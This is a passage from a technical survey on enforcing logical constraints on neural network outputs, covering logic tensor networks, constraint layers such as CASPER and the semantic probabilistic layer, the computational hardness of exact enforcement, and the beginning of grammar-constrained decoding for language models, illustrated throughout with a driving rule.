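Standard LTN treats data as an unordered collection. *sLTN* (Rinaldi and Serafini, 2026) adds positions, such as video frames or graph nodes, and relations between them, such as "next". A designer can then write temporal rules, for example "if the car is waiting at a red light in one frame, and the light is still red in the next, the car is still waiting". A single overall score can improve while some formulas stay badly satisfied, so the software can also keep a separate loss for each formula and combine the gradients in a way that reduces conflicts. The paper illustrates the system with small examples and leaves systematic testing to future work.

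*Temporal Logic Tensor Networks* (Mota, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2026) represents time using both states and events. A state, such as having the ball, has a truth value in every frame. An event, such as a kick, has a fuzzy interval, with a gradual start and end, that a network learns to predict. A football pass requires that the kick come before a teammate gains the ball and that no opponent gain it in between. The system checks the second condition only between the two events, which saves computation on long videos. The evidence again consists of illustrations on synthetic data.

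De Santis, Park and Zanichelli (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks*, tested their extension on real records. Their networks predicted how a case would turn out from its first few events, using four logs that included hospital treatment for sepsis and traffic fines. On the sepsis log, a logic tensor network trained on labels alone had an F1 score of 69.1 out of 100. Adding the rules in the standard way cut this to 18.8, because the network satisfied the rules without learning to predict. On the other three logs, adding the rules lowered F1 by 3 to 21 points.

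Their remedy starts by giving the labels 80 percent of the weight and the rules 20 percent. The system then scores each rule by how well and how consistently the network satisfies it on separate validation data, drops the low-scoring rules and continues training with the rest. This raised F1 to 75.8 on the sepsis log, and F1 on the other logs was 1 to 4 points higher than with training on labels alone. The gain was larger on a sepsis test set with many more cases that follow the rules than the training data, where F1 was 90.0, compared with 73.3 for an ordinary network.

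These figures measure how often the predictions are correct, not how often they obey the rules. The remedy also suits rules that serve as hints better than mandatory ones, because De Santis and colleagues' method would remove a safety rule that the network often breaks.

### What a high truth value rules out

For one scene and one simple rule, a high truth value can rule out a violation. Suppose a system applies a threshold of 0.5 to its outputs. It then breaks the driving rule only if the pedestrian or red-light value is at least 0.5 and the "stop" value is below 0.5. In that case, the product operators give the implication a truth value below 0.75, so a value of 0.75 or more means the system did not break the rule in that scene.

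Averaging over scenes weakens this inference. If 999 scenes satisfy the rule perfectly and one violates it outright, "for all" scores 0.97 at p = 2. Ruling out a violation in any of the 1,000 scenes requires a score above 0.992. Even a perfect score would apply only to those scenes, because LTN, like the semantic loss, imposes only soft constraints.

A perfect score is also weak evidence about what else follows from the rules. Badreddine and colleagues trained a system on the single formula "A or B", starting with both truth values at 0. The gradient raised both equally, so all ten runs ended with A and B completely true. Looking up A's truth value would then wrongly suggest that A follows from "A or B". A second search, which tried to make A false while keeping the formula true, found a counterexample. When such a search finds nothing, LTN treats the conclusion as valid, although the search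 may have missed a counterexample.

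## Output layers that cannot violate a constraint

A constraint layer enforces its constraint through arithmetic, so the guarantee holds for blurred images, rare scenes and even an untrained network. The designer still has to decide how the layer should repair a forbidden output, which affects accuracy and safety.

### The maximum rule

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, built one of the simplest such layers. They designed it for hierarchies of labels, with rules such as "if the image shows the stomach, it shows the gastrointestinal system". For a rule "if A, then B", the layer replaces B's output with the larger of the two. The driving rule has the same form, with two conditions:

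new stop = max(stop, pedestrian, red light)

Suppose the network gives 0.8 for a pedestrian, 0.1 for a red light and 0.4 for "stop". The layer raises "stop" to 0.8. "Stop" is now at least as high as either condition, so it passes any threshold that either of them passes. This proves that the output satisfies the rule, assuming all outputs share one threshold. If the system reported pedestrians above 0.5 but stopped only above 0.9, an output of 0.8 for both would still break the rule.

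Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz extended the layer to rules with several conditions, some of them negated. Take the rule "if the light is red and no officer is waving traffic through, stop". The layer finds the lowest value among the conditions, counting a negated condition as 1 minus its value, and raises "stop" to that level if it is lower. With 0.9 for the red light and 0.2 for the officer, "stop" becomes at least 0.8. The rules must not form a loop that passes through a negated condition. For example, "if not A, then B" and "if not B, then A" allow two equally small repairs, adding A or adding B, and the rules give no basis for choosing between them.

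Rules of this kind can only add labels, so they cannot require that a traffic light is not both red and green. Yet 214 of the 243 constraints that Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote for driving videos forbid a pair of labels in this way. CCN+, a successor from 2024, also covers these constraints. Konathala and colleagues describe it as clamping each output into an interval. For instance, if "red" is 0.8, an upper limit of 0.2 on "green" ensures that only "red" passes a threshold of 0.5. PiShield is a software package that compiles written rules into a layer of this type. It corrects a network's predictions and, unlike the shields used in reinforcement learning, has no model of the environment.

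### Which output to change

Lowering the pedestrian value to 0.4 would also satisfy the driving rule, as raising "stop" to 0.8 does. But with a threshold of 0.5, lowering the pedestrian value would make the system report no pedestrian and drive on. There is no logical reason to prefer either repair, because "if there is a pedestrian, stop" is equivalent to "if the car does not stop, there is no pedestrian".

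The maximum rule raises the output for the conclusion and leaves the output for the condition unchanged. This suits driving, where a needless stop is usually less harmful than hitting someone. In other tasks, lowering the output for the condition may be more accurate. If a network recognises animals reliably but often predicts "dog" when there is no dog, lowering "dog" makes more sense than raising "animal".

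Giunchiglia and colleagues measured how the threshold affects violations on their driving videos. The violation rate of the six ordinary models was lowest at a threshold of 0.1, where it was still above 90 percent, and it reached 99 percent at 0.9. Most predictions broke about two constraints. Missing labels may explain many of these violations. One constraint requires every box to have an agent, such as a car or pedestrian, and another requires a location for every agent except traffic lights, so a prediction with no labels breaks both. But all six models also made contradictory predictions, sometimes labeling a traffic light as both red and green.

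A solver repaired these predictions by finding the set of label changes with the lowest total penalty that satisfies all 243 constraints, which took about a millisecond at most. At first every change carried the same penalty, so the solver changed as few labels as possible. This lowered accuracy for all six models, though the average fell only slightly, from 29.57 to 29.30 on a scale of 0 to 100. The penalty was then raised for changing labels that the model usually gets right and was confident about. With this change, no model lost accuracy, and the average rose slightly from the original 29.57 to 29.64.

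### Keeping probability only on valid outputs

The semantic probabilistic layer of Ahmed and colleagues works with whole assignments instead of single outputs. For an input x and an assignment y, it computes

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

q is the probability before the constraint applies, c is 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, and Z is the sum of q · c over all assignments. Multiplying by zero removes every forbidden assignment, and dividing by Z makes the rest sum to 1. The guarantee requires only that at least one valid assignment has q above zero.

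Take a pedestrian value of 0.8 and a "stop" value of 0.4, with no red light, and assume for simplicity that q treats the two as independent. The forbidden case, a pedestrian and no stop, has probability 0.48. Removing it and rescaling the rest gives:

| Pedestrian | Stop | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

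The total probability of "stop" rises from 0.4 to 0.77, and that of a pedestrian falls from 0.8 to 0.62. The layer makes both repairs at once, and the probabilities determine their relative sizes.

Choosing the most probable valid assignment is sensible if the probabilities are accurate, but it is not always cautious. If the network outputs a probability of 0.55 for "pedestrian" and 0.3 for "stop", the most probable valid assignment is "no pedestrian, no stop". The maximum rule would have raised "stop" to 0.55, and the car would have stopped.

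The layer can represent dependencies between outputs because both q and c are circuits, and the network sets the numerical parameters of q for each input. For example, it can give "only red" and "only green" a probability of one half each, which independent outputs cannot do. The formula can also refer to the input. In the shortest-path task, it limits each path to the edges present in the input grid. As with the semantic loss, the time per prediction grows with the size of the circuit.

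*MultiplexNet* (2021) presents a layer that also handles arithmetic constraints, such as "the speed is zero or the distance to the next car is at least 5 metres". The formula must be written as a list of alternatives, any one of which satisfies it. The output layer has a separate transformation for each alternative, as Giunchiglia and colleagues explain in their survey. For instance, a transformation can keep a distance at 5 or more by adding a positive number to 5. The output satisfies the formula whichever alternative the system selects. However, the list can become extremely long, and Ahmed and colleagues judged the method impractical for even moderately complex constraints.

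### Setting the last layer's weights with a solver

In *DeepSaDe*, Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023) choose the weights of the last layer so that no permitted input can lead to a forbidden output. The result is an ordinary network that needs no extra step to correct its outputs. One of their examples is a rule that a moving vehicle must stop whenever something appears in its path.

To cover infinitely many inputs without testing each one, the method starts from a lower and an upper limit for each input and calculates the limits of each neuron in turn. For example, if two inputs lie between 0 and 1, twice the first minus three times the second must lie between −3 and 2. Repeating this up to the second-to-last layer gives a range for each value the last layer can receive. If the rule holds for every combination of values in those ranges, it holds for every permitted input.

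At each training step, the method first tries a few sets of last-layer weights that should reduce the loss, and keeps the first set that satisfies the rule. If none does, it calls a solver, a program that searches for numbers satisfying logical and arithmetic conditions. The solver looks for weights that must satisfy the rule and should fit as many training examples as possible. If it finds no solution near the current weights, the method tries again in a random direction.

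Ordinary training then adjusts the earlier layers. This changes the ranges and can break the guarantee, so Goyal and colleagues always save the network as it was before that adjustment.

The guarantee covers only inputs within chosen bounds, which default to the lowest and highest values in the training data. The rule's condition must also be about the input itself, which the network copies directly to its second-to-last layer. The condition can be about the distance to an object if a sensor reports that distance, but it cannot be "there is a pedestrian" if the input is a camera image, because no pixel or simple combination of pixels indicates a pedestrian.

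### How CASPER works

CASPER, the layer by Konathala and colleagues, is for variables with a fixed list of possible values, such as colours or digits. It sets their values one at a time, in an order the designer chooses.

Assigning variables one at a time can leave a later variable with no valid value. Suppose one rule is "if there is a pedestrian, stop" and another is "if an ambulance is close behind, do not stop". If the layer first sets "pedestrian" to true and then sets "ambulance close behind" to true, neither value of "stop" satisfies both rules.

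CASPER avoids this by compiling the rules once, before the system runs. The compiler starts with the last variable, "stop", and looks for rules that could together leave it with no permitted value. For each such combination, it adds a rule on the earlier variables that prevents the conflict. Here, the added rule is "there is never both a pedestrian and an ambulance close behind". The compiler then sets "stop" aside and does the same for the variable before it.

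Konathala and colleagues proved that if the earlier choices satisfy the compiled rules, the next variable always has at least one permitted value. By induction, the final output satisfies every rule, provided the rules are consistent.

The ambulance example also shows that guaranteeing faulty rules can make a correct output false. A street can contain both a pedestrian and an ambulance, but the two rules don't allow this. If the network detects both, the layer keeps whichever comes first in the order and removes the other from the output.

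When the system runs, the layer checks whether the network's most probable value for the current variable is permitted, given the choices already made. If it is, the layer changes nothing. Otherwise, the layer selects the most probable permitted value and shifts the probabilities just enough to make it the most probable overall. This shift is a projection, a move to the nearest point that meets a condition.

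This is how the layer raised yellow from 0.3 to 0.405 and lowered the competing colour from 0.5 to 0.395 in the paper's colour example. It divided their combined 0.8 almost equally, giving yellow 0.01 more, and left the third colour at 0.2.

Finding the exact nearest point requires sorting the probabilities, so CASPER uses a faster approximation. It takes the selected value's probability and every probability at least as high, and replaces them all with their average. Suppose the probabilities are 0.1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.15, and only the first value is permitted. Ignoring the small margin, the exact projection gives 0.3, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.15, while the approximation gives 0.25 for all four. Both methods select the same value, and later variables depend only on that selection, so the approximation never changes the final prediction.

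The order of the variables can change the repair completely. The table compares the repairs for a pedestrian value of 0.8 and a "stop" value of 0.4.

| Method | Pedestrian | Stop | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 0.8 | 0.4 | Pedestrian, no stop (violation) |
| Maximum rule | 0.8 | 0.8 | Pedestrian, stop |
| Lowering the condition | 0.4 | 0.4 | No pedestrian, no stop |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 0.62 | 0.77 | Pedestrian, stop |
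| CASPER, pedestrian first | 0.8 | 0.505 | Pedestrian, stop |
| CASPER, stop first | 0.495 | 0.4 | No pedestrian, no stop |

If "stop" comes first, CASPER keeps the network's prediction that the car drives on and then has to remove the "pedestrian" label. Both orders guarantee that the output satisfies the constraint. For a driving system, the designer would need to put labels for what the camera sees before labels for what the car does.

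### CASPER's results

Konathala and colleagues tested the layer on Warcraft maps, sums of handwritten digits and Sudoku. They stopped any method that took more than five seconds per training example.

| Warcraft maps (percent) | Valid path | Lowest cost | Within 10 percent of lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 by 12: plain network | 62.5 | 59.7 | 61.8 |
| 12 by 12: CCN+ | 100 | 74.2 | 84.2 |
| 12 by 12: CASPER | 100 | 78.7 | 91.4 |
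| 30 by 30: plain network | 6.4 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| 30 by 30: CASPER | 100 | 12.1 | 40.5 |

CCN+ ran out of time on the larger maps, and the semantic probabilistic layer ran out of time on both sizes. The layer's timeouts depend on how the researchers wrote the path constraint. Ahmed and colleagues had earlier tested their layer on Warcraft maps with a different formula, and it finished and got 78.2 percent of whole paths exactly right. CASPER got 73.9 percent exactly right on the 12-by-12 maps. The two figures are hard to compare because the set-ups differ, but they are not evidence that CASPER is more accurate where both methods can run.

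Konathala and colleagues say CASPER needs no problem-specific engineering beyond writing the constraints, but writing them for the Warcraft maps took considerable ingenuity. Rules linking each square to its neighbours would have been too hard to compile, so the researchers described a route as a sequence of squares, one for each step. Such a route can contain loops, which a separate program removes afterwards. At each step, they also excluded squares that the route could not yet have reached or from which it could no longer reach the goal in time. For the larger maps, this cut compilation from 32 hours to 16 minutes.

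The low share of lowest-cost paths on the larger maps seems to come from the network rather than the layer. When the network instead predicted the square at each step, about 7 percent of routes had the lowest cost. An exact search using the same probabilities, limited to routes that go only right and down, reached 6.3 percent. The network's predictions were not precise enough to identify which of several neighbouring routes had the lowest cost, and a rule that only defines what counts as a path cannot add that information.

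In the digit task, the network reads a set of handwritten digits and separately predicts their sum. The constraint is that the predicted sum must match the digits.

| Correct sums (percent) | No layer | Layer added after training | Layer in training and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 digits | 4.3 | 84.0 | 85.8 |
| 64 digits | 1.7 | 49.0 | 47.4 |
| 256 digits | 0.8 | 7.8 | 10.3 |

The network's reading of single digits hardly changed despite these large gains. It was about 99 percent correct in every case. At that rate, the network would read all 16 digits correctly about 85 percent of the time, so adding up the predicted digits would have done about as well as the layer. CASPER's advantage is that it scales to more digits. It could process 1,024, while CCN+ and the semantic probabilistic layer ran out of time on anything beyond two. However, only 2.4 percent of CASPER's 1,024-digit sums were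 correct.

The guarantee also did not always bring the highest accuracy. On adding two 100-digit numbers, CASPER got 13.8 percent of the answers exactly right, while DeepSoftLog got 28.0 percent. DeepSoftLog has no general guarantee, but it uses a hand-written procedure for carrying digits.

The Sudoku test used 500 puzzles with handwritten digits as clues. One network read the clues, a second filled in the board, and CASPER corrected the result. With CASPER, 66.0 percent of the boards were completely right, compared with 25.2 percent for the best alternative.

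This is partly because the guarantee did not cover the whole board. Compiling all the Sudoku rules together would have been too hard, so the layer enforced "no repeated digit" separately for each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. Every cell belongs to three of these groups, so a correction that fixes a row can break a column. A proper Sudoku has only one solution, so each wrong board must break a rule or contain a wrong clue.

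In the full system, another network then blanked out the cells that seemed unreliable, and a conventional logic program that could apply all the rules together completed the board. This raised the share of correct boards to 84.7 percent, compared with 81.0 percent for the best alternative. Much of CASPER's advantage therefore disappeared once the logic program had completed the boards.

### Training with the layer or adding it afterwards

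A designer can add such a layer to a trained network, even one whose weights are inaccessible, or also include it during training. Including it in training may work better because the network can adapt to the layer's corrections, but the usual loss can then push the network in the wrong direction.

In a driving version of an example from Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, the car should stop for a reason other than a pedestrian, and the network gives 0.3 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for "stop". The maximum rule raises "stop" to 0.3, which is still too low. Because this 0.3 comes from the pedestrian output, ordinary training increases the pedestrian value, although no pedestrian is there, and leaves the network's own "stop" value unchanged. Their modified loss lets a condition raise the conclusion only when the condition is labeled true. They proved that this always pushes each output in the right direction.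 Networks trained with this loss did better than earlier methods on 20 hierarchical datasets and, with the more general rules, on 16 others.

A network trained this way may learn only part of the task and rely on the layer for the rest. In a small test, one label covered a rectangle, and a broader label covered both that rectangle and a second one. When the rectangles were apart, the layer supplied the broader label everywhere in the first rectangle, so removing the layer would have eliminated those correct predictions.

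CASPER has a different training problem. It averages the selected value with competing values, so training adjusts them all by the same amount and cannot widen the gaps between them. Konathala and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the size of the layer's corrections, which raised the share of lowest-cost paths on the smaller maps from 77.5 to 78.7 percent.

Training with CASPER added as little on the larger maps as on the smaller ones. The share of lowest-cost paths was 11.5 percent without the layer in training and 12.1 percent with it. For digit sums, training with the layer changed accuracy by −1.6 to +2.5 percentage points. For these tasks, a designer who already has a good network has little reason to retrain it with the layer.

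The driving videos gave a different result, with most of the gain in accuracy coming from training. Giunchiglia and colleagues added a fuzzy-logic penalty to the loss, which raised average accuracy from 29.57 to 30.25 with the Łukasiewicz operators but hardly reduced the number of predictions that broke a constraint. Correcting the outputs as well raised accuracy to 30.35 and guaranteed that no prediction broke a constraint.

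Errors in the labels complicate both approaches. Giunchiglia and colleagues dropped the rule that a vehicle cannot move both towards and away from the camera car, because some human-made labels broke it. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) notes that the labels also break a rule any real application would need, that a vehicle cannot be both incoming and outgoing. A layer that enforced this rule could never reproduce the faulty labels, so its measured accuracy could fall even as its outputs became more correct.

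## Why exact enforcement is computationally hard

Several of these layers ran out of time on problems that look small, such as adding a few handwritten digits. How hard a constraint is to enforce depends on its form and on which of four tasks the system must perform.

### Four tasks

Checking one output means putting its values into the formula and working out whether the formula is true. This takes time proportional to the formula's length.

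Finding a valid output means finding any assignment that satisfies the formula. This is the satisfiability problem (SAT), and programs that solve it are called SAT solvers.

To stay as close as possible to the network's own prediction, a system needs to find the most probable valid output.

**Computing the probability that an output is valid** is weighted model counting, which both the semantic loss and the semantic probabilistic layer require.

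Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast method can check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method. #P (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has, and #P-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in #P.

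Finding a valid output is NP-hard. Finding the most probable valid output is at least as hard, because solving that problem also produces a valid output.

Computing the probability that the formula is satisfied is #P-hard, because a fast way to compute it would also be a fast way to count satisfying assignments. If each of the n variables has a probability of 0.5, every assignment has probability 1/2ⁿ, so multiplying the formula's probability by 2ⁿ gives the number of satisfying assignments. For the driving rule, this is 5/8 × 8 = 5.

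These labels describe the worst case over all formulas, and some families of formulas are easier. The table assumes that the network's outputs are independent.

| Task | Any formula | Rankings of n items | Rules that only forbid pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check one output | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Find a valid output | NP-hard | Fast | Fast |
| Find the most probable valid output | NP-hard | Fast | NP-hard |
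| Compute the probability of validity | #P-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |

Any order of the items is a valid ranking, and finding the most probable one is like assigning workers to jobs, a problem with well-known fast algorithms. A system could therefore enforce valid rankings on every prediction, even when there are too many items to feasibly compute the semantic loss.

If the rules only forbid pairs of labels, such as red and green, setting every label to false satisfies every rule. But if the network gives every label a probability of 0.6, the most probable valid output is the largest set of labels that contains no forbidden pair, and finding that set is NP-hard.

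### When circuits stay small

Compiling a formula into a circuit does the hard computation before the system runs. Xu and colleagues note that compilation is efficient for formulas of bounded treewidth. Treewidth is measured on a graph that has a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that appear in the same constraint. It is roughly the number of variables that a procedure must consider together as it works through the graph piece by piece. A chain, in which each variable is linked only to the next, has treewidth 1. Its circuit grows in proportion to the chain's length, but circuits can grow exponentially with treewidth.

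Low treewidth is sufficient for a small circuit but not necessary. The rule "exactly one of n variables is true" links every variable to every other, which gives it the highest possible treewidth. Its circuit is still small because it tracks only two probabilities.

A ranking requires the circuit to track much more. A circuit that fills the positions in order has to distinguish every set of items it may already have placed, and n items have 2ⁿ such sets. That is 16 sets for four kinds of sushi, 1,024 for ten, about a million for 20 and about 10¹⁵ for 50. Even the best circuit of this kind grows exponentially with n.

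Sudoku reaches the limit sooner. The figures below come from *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026), except for the numbers of possible boards for the two smaller sizes, which follow from simple arithmetic.

| Board | Possible boards | Valid boards | Exact compilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 4.3 billion | 288 | Works |
| 6 by 6 | about 10²⁸ | 28,200,960 | Only with the best compilers |
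| 9 by 9 | about 2 × 10⁷⁷ | about 6.67 × 10²¹ | Beyond all existing compilers |

Mathematicians could count the valid 9-by-9 Sudoku boards partly because the rules are symmetrical: swapping every 1 with every 2, for example, turns one valid board into another. A network that assigns different probabilities to each cell breaks these symmetries, so the known total does not help. An ordinary program can still solve a newspaper Sudoku in a fraction of a second because it only has to find one board.

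### Approximating the gradient

Training needs the gradient of the probability of validity. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt, 2024) examined whether this gradient is easier to compute than the probability itself. The gradient for one output is the probability of satisfying the formula when that output is true, minus the probability when it is false. Suppose the probabilities in the driving rule are 0.3 for a pedestrian, 0.2 for a red light and 0.4 for "stop". If "stop" is true, the rule is certain to hold. If it is false, the rule holds with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the gradient for "stop" is 1 − 0.56 = 0.44.

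Since each gradient is the difference between two weighted counts, computing it exactly is as hard as counting. Maene and colleagues showed that it is NP-hard even to compute an estimate that is very likely to be within a chosen percentage of the true value. They measure error as a percentage because gradients can be tiny. If every gradient is around one billionth, an estimate of zero has almost no absolute error but provides no training signal.

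The simplest approximation is to draw random outputs and check each one. This takes more draws as valid outputs become less likely. If only one assignment of 30 variables is valid and the network gives each variable a probability of 0.5, about one draw in a billion succeeds.

This problem can disappear during training. As the network becomes confident, most of the probability may fall on one set of values that is enough to satisfy the formula, which makes sampling fast. Maene and colleagues observed this with a network that learned to read digits from pairs of images labeled only with their sum, such as 1720 and 2196 with the label 3916. Sampled gradients were useless for about the first 700 training steps, but after that they were close to the exact ones. However, the network had reached that point by training on exact gradients, which would be infeasible to compute for larger problems.

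They also proved that sampling may become fast too late to help. In the worst case, the number of variables the network can get wrong before sampling becomes slow stays fixed as the formula grows. If that number were 10, the network would need to get 90 percent of 100 variables right, but 99.9 percent of 10,000.

Their own estimator, WeightME, samples only valid assignments, in proportion to their probabilities. For the driving rule, "stop" is true in 54 percent of these samples, while the network gives it only 0.4, so training should raise it. The estimator turns this difference into a gradient for the logarithm of the probability:

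0.543 / 0.4 − 0.457 / 0.6 ≈ 0.60

This equals 0.44 / 0.736, the exact value. WeightME is unbiased, meaning its estimates are correct on average. The number of samples it needs does not grow with the size of the formula, as long as the two percentages differ by at least a fixed margin. In this example, the bound is about 9,000 samples for a 95 percent chance of being within 10 percent of the true gradient.

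Drawing valid samples is the difficult step. The number of calls to a SAT solver grows only logarithmically with the number of variables, but a single call can take exponential time.

Maene and colleagues compared estimated gradients with exact ones on 274 formulas from model-counting competitions and on the constraints for driving videos. The scores below measure how closely the directions of the two gradients agree, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

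| Method | Competition formulas | Driving constraints |
|---|---|---|
| WeightME, 100 samples | 0.72 to 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Fuzzy logic, product operators | 0.54 to 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Random outputs, 10,000 samples | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0.01 |

On the driving constraints, fuzzy logic did almost as well with a small fraction of the computation. The WeightME tests also used a sampler chosen for speed, which lacks the formal guarantee that the theorem needs. In a separate test on 33 easier formulas, none of the fast approximations could reliably train the outputs to satisfy the formula, even when 90 percent of the variables started out correct.

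### Approximate counting

Marra and colleagues note that training can often use a rough signal, but certifying a system's behaviour in use may take far more computation. Most approximations are designed for training and do not guarantee valid outputs.

One approach to counting divides the assignments at random into many groups, counts the valid ones in a single group and scales up. This can give an estimate that is very likely to be close. Another approach produces guaranteed bounds. *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) fixes variables one at a time and checks whether the values fixed so far already determine whether the formula is true.

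With the same driving probabilities, the search might start with "stop". If "stop" is true, the rule holds whatever the other values are, so the probability of satisfying the rule is at least 0.4. If "stop" is false and there is a pedestrian, which has probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, the rule fails, so the probability of satisfying it is at most 0.82. The search can end with a certified range of 0.4 to 0.82, or continue until both bounds reach 0.736. On sums of numbers with seven or more digits, the full search finished, but ProbLog, an established exact system, ran out of time.

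Such bounds describe the network's probabilities and do not make its chosen output valid. But a lower bound above zero means the search has found valid outputs, so the system could return one of them. If the lower bound is still zero when time runs out, the system has no valid output to return.

An approximation can also count valid outputs accurately without representing the constraint well. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* compresses a constraint into a chain of small numerical tables, and its estimates were often orders of magnitude closer than those of earlier methods. On 9-by-9 Sudoku, however, some heavily compressed versions estimated the number of valid boards well but were poor at telling valid boards from invalid ones.

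### Keeping only the best proofs

A proof here is a set of facts sufficient to establish a conclusion. *Scallop* (2023), a programming language for combining networks with rules, can keep only the k most probable proofs and count over those. Counting is still #P-hard in principle, but k is small, and the developers recommend starting with 3. Keeping only the top k proofs gave the best accuracy on most of their test tasks.

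Dropping proofs can distort training. The driving rule holds if the car stops (probability 0.4) or if there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light (probability 0.56). With k = 1, only the second, more probable proof remains, so training would lower the pedestrian and red-light probabilities and never raise the probability of "stop". With k = 2, the calculation is exact because both proofs remain.

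When a system keeps only some proofs, an answer with a kept proof still follows from the facts in that proof, as long as the rules do not use negation. With negation, dropping a proof that an enemy is present can make the system overestimate the probability of "no enemy". An answer with no kept proof gets a probability of zero, even if it is correct. If the system uses the count only as a training loss, the constraint stays soft.

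### Training a network to do the counting

van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues (2022), in *A-NeSI*, replaced counting with a second network. To train it, they generate random probabilities, draw an assignment from them and run the rules to get the result. The second network learns to predict results from probabilities, and its gradients then train the network that reads the images. Its running time grows only polynomially, but its errors bias the gradients.

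On sums of two 15-digit numbers, where exact methods timed out, A-NeSI got about 76 percent right, which is as good as 99 percent accuracy on each digit would allow. It read the digits and then applied the ordinary rules of addition. When the second network predicted the sum directly, accuracy was only 55 to 62 percent. On 30-by-30 Warcraft maps, A-NeSI found the lowest-cost path 17 percent of the time, probably because the second network was too inaccurate.

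Accuracy depends heavily on how the random probabilities are chosen. It fell to 0.03 percent on 15-digit sums when the second network trained only on the probabilities that came up during training. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) calls the need to choose them a significant limitation and notes that A-NeSI had been tried only on particular neurosymbolic problems.

A-NeSI guarantees valid outputs only with a symbolic pruner, which removes every choice that cannot lead to a valid result. For example, if two digits must sum to 13, the first cannot be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Finding these choices is easy for addition, but deciding whether a partial output can still be completed is in general a SAT problem, and a similar problem arises for unfinished text in constrained decoding. A weaker pruner that misses some choices that cannot be completed can leave the system with no permitted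 choice, and it must then go back and try again.

### Simplifying the constraint

A designer can replace a difficult constraint with a simpler one. If the replacement is stricter, every output that satisfies it also satisfies the original. For instance, counting paths across a map is easy if they may go only right and down. However, the system can then no longer return any other path, and it may find no valid path where one exists. A looser replacement never rules out a correct output, but it can let forbidden ones through.

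Another option is to split a constraint into parts. *Relational Neurosymbolic Markov Models* (De Smet, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) divides a long sequence into time steps and each step into groups of variables. It calculates exactly within each small group and uses sampling to connect the steps, so the rules still hold. However, a sampled state may have no valid successor, in which case the system has to continue from other samples.

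Many methods go further and multiply the probabilities of the parts as if they were independent. This loses any guarantee for the whole, though it can still work for training. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* reports that this approach estimated the number of valid Sudoku boards as near zero, yet networks trained with it read about 99 percent of the Sudoku digits correctly. It did much worse on long sums, where a carried 1 must be the same in the column that produces it and in the next column, but separate calculations allow the two to differ.

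### Generating and checking

Because checking whether an output satisfies the constraints is much easier than finding one that does, a system can generate candidate outputs and return the first that passes the check. Every output it returns is then valid, however the network produced it, but the system may not return any.

If the system draws candidates at random from the network, the average number of draws needed to get a valid output is 1 divided by the probability of one. For the driving rule this is 1 / 0.736, or about 1.4. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the same probability, so a loss of L means an average of e^L draws. A loss of 0.05 means about 1.05 draws, and a loss of 20 means about 485 million. Training with a soft constraint can therefore make it practical to enforce the same constraint as a hard one.

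The outputs that generate-and-check accepts have the same probabilities that a semantic probabilistic layer would give them, if both start from the same network. The layer needs a large circuit to achieve this, while generate-and-check has to produce and discard candidates that violate the constraint. If the network always returns its most probable output, a second attempt gives the same result, so generate-and-check needs another source of candidates.

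When time runs out, the system can return nothing, pass the last candidate to a solver for repair, or use a fallback known to be valid. For the driving rule, "stop" is always valid. Many constraints have no such simple fallback. Marra and colleagues mention systems in which a language model writes mathematical proofs and a program such as Lean checks them. If no candidate passes, the system has no proof, but the theorem may still be true.

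### What SAT solvers can do

Enforcing hard constraints can be practical even though it is NP-hard. Engineers routinely use SAT solvers to check chip designs and to find compatible versions of software packages. Marra and colleagues note that solvers can handle problems with millions of variables, and they reject the general claim that symbolic methods cannot scale. Formulas from real applications often have structure that solvers can exploit, such as a variable whose value determines many others. A solver can also prove that no valid output exists, which repeated sampling cannot do.

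Finding the valid correction with the lowest penalty is NP-hard in general, but on the driving videos Giunchiglia and colleagues' solver took only about a millisecond.

This success does not extend equally to the other tasks. In tests by Maene and colleagues, solvers that look for the most probable valid assignment timed out after five minutes on some formulas that an exact compiler could process when given no time limit. Finding a valid 9-by-9 Sudoku board is easy, but nobody can compute the exact probability of validity for arbitrary network outputs. Hardness is therefore a greater obstacle to the semantic loss and the semantic probabilistic layer than to a system that only has to return a valid output.

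Unpredictable solving time remains a problem for systems that must respond immediately. A solver that usually takes a millisecond may occasionally take minutes, which is too long for a car that needs a valid action as it approaches a crossing. A compiled circuit takes the same time for every input, so engineers can measure that time in advance.

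## Grammar-constrained decoding in language models

Programs that receive text from a language model often need it in an exact format, such as JSON (a common notation for structured data) or a database query. A single missing bracket can make the text unusable. Grammar-constrained decoding prevents such errors by blocking tokens that would break the format as the model writes. Many systems for running language models now offer it.

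### One generation step

At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A parser tracks the text's position in the grammar and finds which tokens can come next while still allowing a valid text. The decoder sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities, which are zero for the excluded tokens and sum to 1 for the rest. The decoder picks the next token from the allowed tokens.

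For the car controller that accepts only "stop" and "go", the model might give these probabilities for the first token:

| First token | Model's probability | Can still become a command | After blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.4 | no | 0 |
| stop | 0.3 | yes | 0.6 |
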